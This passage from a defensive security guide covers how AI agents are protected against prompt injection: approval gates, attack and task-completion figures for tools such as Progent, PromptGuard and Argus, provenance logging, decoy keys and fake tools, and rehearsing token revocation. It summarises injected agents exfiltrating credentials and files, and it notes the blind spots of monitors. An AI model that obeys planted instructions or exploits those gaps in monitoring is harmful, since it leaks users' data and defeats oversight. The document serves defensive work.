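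The last design looks best, but its figures are accurate only if a person answers every approval request correctly. In that case, adding approvals to the access rules prevents six more attacks. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. A reviewer with the same refusal rate would stop about one of those six attacks, so about nine attacks in total would still succeed. A report should state who answered the approval requests, or whether software approved them all.

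In the Progent re-test on Slack, successful attacks fell by 81% under the standard attack, while completed tasks fell by 56%. By the same comparison, Progent was more selective than random stopping, although some of the drop in successful attacks could come from the agent doing less.

Task completion under attack should be measured separately because an attacker who cannot steal anything may still be able to stop the work. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o with PromptGuard completed 60.0% of tasks on the AgentDyn benchmark without an attack but only 20.8% under attack. When PromptGuard detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed.

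A reviewer who looks only at completed tasks can also miss false alarms, which someone still has to investigate. In Kashyap and colleagues' tests with GLM-5.2, Argus raised an alert in 27.9% of harmless runs. Yet the share of tasks completed fell only from 98.4% to 97.6%, because Argus usually stopped one command and let the agent try another way.

### Noticing a failure in operation

In the theft from Claude Cowork, an ordinary log would have shown only an authorised upload to Anthropic's own service. A record of where each piece of data came from could also have shown that the account key was from a document, not from the user.

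For each consequential call, the owner should log the exact arguments, where they came from, the user's original request, which credential the call used, and the rule or person that allowed it. The log should identify the credential without containing it, and be stored where the agent cannot alter it. The log will contain text that attackers wrote, so any agent that helps investigate an incident has to treat it as untrusted input.

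Argus tracks where data came from at a level below tool calls. When a program opens a credential file, Argus marks that program as having touched sensitive data. The mark passes to files the program writes, programs it starts and programs that receive its output. If a marked program tries to contact an address the user did not name, Argus pauses the connection and has a model judge it, even if the address is on the general allowlist. Argus can therefore link a command that reads a key to a later command that uploads it.

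Like labels, a careful record of this kind has to list everything in the model's context as a possible origin, and after a long session that list may be too broad to be useful. Argus also does not cover attacks that use only authorised actions, such as writing false content into a file the user asked the agent to edit.

A decoy credential gives a clearer signal. It looks like a real key but grants no access, and the service that issued it raises an alert when someone tries to use it. Security teams have long used this method against human intruders. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes decoy passwords that reveal when somebody has stolen and cracked a password file. An owner can put a different decoy in each environment, so an alert shows where the leak happened.

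Decoys can also be tools. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes giving an agent fake tools that no legitimate task needs, and treats any call to one as a confirmed injection. That is probably too strong, because agents make odd choices even without an attacker. The coding assistant that leaked live passwords during a routine code review would have picked up a decoy key too. A call to a fake tool is still a good reason to pause the agent and investigate.

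A decoy also misses attacks that never touch it, such as the theft of files from Cowork. According to *Optional Traps*, few studies have compared decoys with an otherwise identical system that lacks them, so there is little evidence of how much they add against AI agents. However, decoys take little effort to set up and can reveal a theft that the ordinary log would not.

An alert limits the damage only if the owner can act on it quickly. The owner must be able to cancel the triage agent's token and also stop the service that grants tokens, because otherwise the agent would get a new one with the next issue. Revocation cannot undo changes the agent has made or recover data it has sent. It works best against a stolen key that an attacker intends to keep using.

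The owner can rehearse all this by using a decoy key from an outside machine and timing how long it takes until GitHub rejects the agent's real token. The owner should then file a test issue to confirm that the agent stays stopped. Before restarting the agent, the owner should delete any memory it saved during the affected session, since that memory may still contain the planted text.
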